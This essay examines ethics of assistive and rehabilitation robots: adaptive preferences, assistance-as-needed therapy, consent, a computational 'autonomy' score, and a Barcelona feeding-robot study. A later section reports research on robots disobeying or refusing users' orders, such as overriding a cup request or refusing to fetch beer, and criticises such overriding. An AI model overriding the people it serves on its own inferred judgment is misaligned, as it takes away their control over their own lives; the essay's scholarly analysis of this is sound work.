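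Nussbaum's list shows how an outsider's standard can go wrong. Early versions included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. Since about 2000, Nussbaum has worded the list more broadly to allow any combination of senses. An engineer's list of what makes a life go well is unlikely to be more reliable.

Barnes's argument doesn't show that every report is accurate, or that disability never makes life harder. A 2023 review by Avram Hiller found that disabled people on average rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and that people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. Hiller doubts that ableism explains the whole difference, but still finds strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. If anything, the variation makes the reports more believable, because people who had trained themselves to call any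 life good would presumably not give such different ratings for different disabilities.

Barnes defends what people say about living with a disability, but adapting to a body is different from adapting to neglect. Ruth may be right that she is happy as a wheelchair user, but she may also have stopped wanting to go out because the lift in her building has been broken since spring.

### Signs of a real case

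Begon favours a test from Ben Colburn, under which a preference is unreliable if the person couldn't accept its real cause as a reason for it. In one of Begon's examples, a woman gives up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She doesn't believe that women are unsuited to science, so once she sees the cause, she has to find another reason for her choice or reconsider it. Suppose Ruth says she no longer likes having friends to supper, and the cause is the aide's sighing. If she noticed this, she would probably be annoyed and invite them. But if she has given up baking because kneading tires her and she would rather spend the energy on chess, she already knows the reason and stands by it.

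The test misses people who have fully accepted a low opinion of themselves. Someone who believes that university is "not for people like them" may know exactly why they never applied and see nothing wrong with the reason. Barnes suggests looking for "a clear disconnect" between the preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. Begon replies that people can absorb everyday prejudice without feeling any distress, and that things we are glad to have chosen can frighten us. Both points seem right, so distress is a reason to ask questions but can't establish whether a preference reflects what the person values.

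Begon's most useful suggestion for robots is to separate two questions that a preference might answer: what would be good for this person now, and what society owes them. A disabled student may sensibly avoid a university that treats disabled people badly. That choice is a good guide to the student's interests as things stand, but it doesn't show that the university is fair. Similarly, if Ruth never asks her wheelchair to take her to the café with three steps, the chair should respect that, but the council shouldn't conclude from the chair's records that nobody wants a ramp.

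Finding that a preference is adaptive also doesn't entitle anyone to override it. Begon thinks that nearly everyone has some preferences with hidden causes, and Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences formed in response to limited options are fully rational. It is better to change the conditions and ask again. A therapist could ask Ruth about cooking in the morning, when she is rested and the aide is out, and lend her the robotic arm for a month. Devin Hamilton found out what he could do in a kitchen by borrowing one. If Ruth tries it and still prefers to have someone else cook, there is very little reason to doubt that preference.

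It would also be fairer to ask these questions about wishes that please other people, because relatives rarely suspect an adaptive preference when someone agrees to more therapy.

### Help that a robot holds back

Therapy creates a different conflict, between what is easy today and what the person will be able to do later. A robot that moves a weak arm perfectly may give the person no reason to use their own muscles. Many rehabilitation robots therefore provide "assistance as needed", giving only as much help as the person needs to complete the movement.

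One common method, which Jeremy Emken, David Reinkensmeyer and colleagues described in 2007, adjusts the robot's push after every attempt:

next push = f × present push + g × error

Because f is slightly below 1, the help fades unless the person makes mistakes. g sets how strongly the robot responds to a mistake. Suppose f is 0.9, g is 1 newton per centimetre, and the robot is lifting with 10 newtons. If the hand reaches the target, the next push is 9 newtons, and after seven such attempts in a row the push has fallen by about half. If the hand instead falls 5 centimetres short on the first attempt, the next push is 14 newtons.

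The fading matters because people tend to slack. In 2008, Eric Wolbrecht and colleagues tested an arm robot with people who had had strokes, and found that without the fading term the participants let the robot take over much of the work. With it, nobody can rely on the robot completely, and the design deliberately makes relying on it slightly unsatisfying. In the example, a person who always relied on 10 newtons of help would always fall about a centimetre short.

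The evidence that holding back help restores useful movement is mixed. George Hornby and colleagues (2008) compared two kinds of walking practice in 48 people with long-standing effects of stroke. A robot guided some people's legs through a symmetrical pattern, while a therapist helped the others only as needed. The therapist's group gained more walking speed, which supports holding back help, but the difference could also reflect other advantages of a human therapist.

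In a British trial of 770 people with weak arms after a stroke, Helen Rodgers and colleagues (2019) tested a robot that helped when a patient couldn't finish a movement. After three months, 44% of the robot group had reached the target for improvement, compared with 42% of those given usual care and 50% of those given extra practice with a therapist. None of these differences was statistically significant. A clinic that asks someone to struggle now so that they can do more later should tell them how uncertain the benefit is.

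### When agreeing to therapy is enough

Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires that the person has not consented. Someone who asks a robot for training has consented to some struggle, much as a runner who hires a coach has consented to being pushed, so the robot can withhold some help without being paternalistic.

The team behind ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a home robot for older people, had to decide how far such an agreement goes. Their tentative ethical framework had five central values: autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people do more for themselves), safety and social connectedness. These can conflict, so the team asked focus groups about invented cases. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report the views of 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the UK.

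In one case, Marie resists the robot's attempts to get her walking because it is uncomfortable. Participants sympathised, but some thought that by accepting the robot she had agreed to work with it. They were more protective of Frank, whose daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum. Many thought it was fine to show him the forum and let him ignore it, and one suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button.

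Draper and colleagues conclude that neither the robot nor anyone else should force Marie to cooperate, because patients can withdraw consent to care. But the provider could take the robot away if she doesn't cooperate, which they think would not be coercion if the goals are reasonable and she understood them in advance. They also deny that she would have an adaptive preference if she put up with the prompts to keep the robot, and compare her to someone who accepts a car on condition that they give the neighbours lifts.

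The comparison works if Marie could manage without the robot. It is much weaker if the robot also brings her water and no one else can, because then she can't realistically refuse it. Draper and colleagues suggest dividing the functions between simpler robots, which would solve most of this problem. They also point out that Marie has a reason to recover slowly if the provider takes the robot back once she has recovered. Dividing the functions would remove that incentive too.

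If a robot will hold back help, the user should consent to that specifically. A person who agreed to "arm therapy" without knowing that the robot's push fades might think they were getting worse. The agreement should also limit when the robot holds back. Someone might want it to make them work for half an hour after breakfast, but to give full help with lifting a cup when they are thirsty. If they say "stop" halfway through a session, the robot should stop, and the therapist can ask later whether they still want the training. Draper and colleagues warn against treating an older person's refusal as a disguised request for company, as an adult might treat a child who won't brush their teeth.

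### A formula for autonomy

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, try to express the right amount of help as a number:

autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c

Need is how much help the person requires, assistance is how much the robot gives, and c is the largest possible gap between them. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. Need and assistance both use a scale from occupational therapy, from 1 (a few encouraging words) to 9 (doing everything for the person), so c is 8.

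Their example is a robot that watches someone sort pills into a weekly box. After the person's first mistake, the robot might estimate their need for help at 2 and say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, it raises its estimate to 3 and suggests which pill to move. Their printed rule for choosing an action omits the absolute-value bars, so read literally it would always select the most help available, but the text makes clear that they want the level of help closest to the estimated need.

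The formula gives the following scores in some invented cases.

| Situation | Need | Assistance | "Autonomy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gives a hint that fits | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The robot sorts the pills unasked | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |
| The robot offers only encouragement to someone who is lost | 9 | 1 | 0.00 |
| The hint fits, but the person doesn't want to take the pills | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The person asks the robot to sort them, to save energy for a visitor | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |

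The first and fourth rows have the same score, although in the fourth the robot is skilfully helping with someone else's plan. The second and fifth rows also have the same score, although in the fifth the person made the decision and the robot carried it out. The formula measures how well help fits need, which the robot estimates partly from progress towards a goal, but it has no term for whose goal that is.

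Fit is still worth measuring. In *Autonomy and Dignity*, Wilson, Lee and colleagues point out that a robot can get someone through every exercise while leaving them few decisions. They propose measuring how much people can do without prompting, but that measures independence. In *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson (2022) defines autonomy more broadly, to include choice, control, identity and independence, and admits that nobody has yet designed the measures. Until someone does, it would be clearer to call the 2018 score "fit" and to find out separately whether the person wants their pills sorted.

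### Disobeying an order to serve a preference

A robot could also try to work out what someone really prefers and act on that instead of on their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this would help. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot starts out not knowing what the person values and learns about it from their orders.

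They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, the gain is largest for people who make the most mistakes, though the robot also takes longer to learn what these people want.

The result changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ruth's robotic arm represents cups only by weight, and she has a light plastic cup, a medium china one and a heavy iron mug. A preference for light cups would explain a request for the plastic one, and a preference for heavy cups a request for the iron one, but neither would explain why she asks for the china cup, which was her grandmother's. The arm would treat every request for it as a mistake and bring her one of the others.

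In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made robots more obedient and did much less harm. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the robot assumes the model is wrong and keeps obeying. This is a good rule for human carers as well, because a carer who can't make sense of a disabled person's request may be missing something.

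Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. The ethical case for obedience is stronger than theirs, because in their model only what the person gets has value, and being obeyed has none of its own. A robot with a perfect model of Ruth's preferences should then overrule her whenever she misjudges which cup she would enjoy. That repeats the mistake of Groll's surgeon, who treated Bob's refusal as strong evidence of what was good for him rather than as his decision.

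The proof also doesn't support overriding adaptive preferences, because it assumes that people know what they value but sometimes make mistakes when giving orders. The fox's order matches its preference, and the doubt is about the preference itself. More orders would only make the robot more confident that the fox dislikes grapes.

Later work is mostly about how a robot should refuse an order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a procedure for guide robots. Before overriding an order, the robot works out the plan behind it and checks whether that plan fits the person's immediate and overall objectives. If a blind person says "go" as a car runs a red light, stopping serves their aim of getting across. But Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, identifies "safety traps", in which a robot keeps avoiding harm and never gets the person where they wanted to go.

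Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot which refuses a request must give its reasons, and that users should be able to override a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects other people. One of their examples is a robot that won't bring a beer because its owner is an alcoholic, which they rank among the refusals that a person may most acceptably reject. If the owner had told the robot last week not to fetch beer, it would at least be following his own instruction, but without one it would be acting on an assumption about what he values.

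Slavkovik and colleagues also want users to accept liability when they override a robot's refusal. That seems reasonable when a passenger wants a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, but it would be a heavy burden on someone who can't get a drink without the robot.

### Yogurt in a Barcelona hospital

A study by Vallès-Peris and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret what people say about a robot, even when they are pleased with it. Nine patients with severe mobility problems each used a modified Obi feeding robot for five snacks. Three patients controlled it with a button, three controlled it by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also talked to them. The robot's degree of autonomy made no noticeable difference to how the snacks went.

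By most ordinary standards, the patients had very little control. They couldn't choose the snack. At first the robot could handle only skimmed yogurt, and when one man tried custard, it fell off the spoon. Setup usually took about 20 minutes but sometimes 45, occasionally with more than seven people in a small shared room. Yet the patients said the robot was good for their autonomy and well-being, and they seemed to enjoy themselves.

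Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this through a relational account of autonomy. The robot brought patients attention from staff, visits from grandchildren and video calls from curious relatives. A roboticist and a nursing assistant were always there to adjust it, so it could work whether the patient was in bed or in a chair. On this account, its effect on autonomy came from the whole network of care, not just the robot.

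This is plausible, and it means the same robot could have the opposite effect if a care agency used it to replace an aide's visits. But the patients' reports are weak evidence about autonomy, because company can make someone happier without giving them any more say in their life. The patients may also have been grateful or expected little, and two of the study's authors had helped build the robot. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond well simply because researchers are paying attention to them.

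Low expectations don't explain everything, since at least one patient asked for custard instead of yogurt. An 86-year-old woman's answers were harder to interpret. She said she didn't like the robot, then that she had liked everything. When the interviewer asked whether she would like to keep eating with it, she said yes, "with all these people." The hospital could learn more about what she valued by offering her the visitors without the robot.
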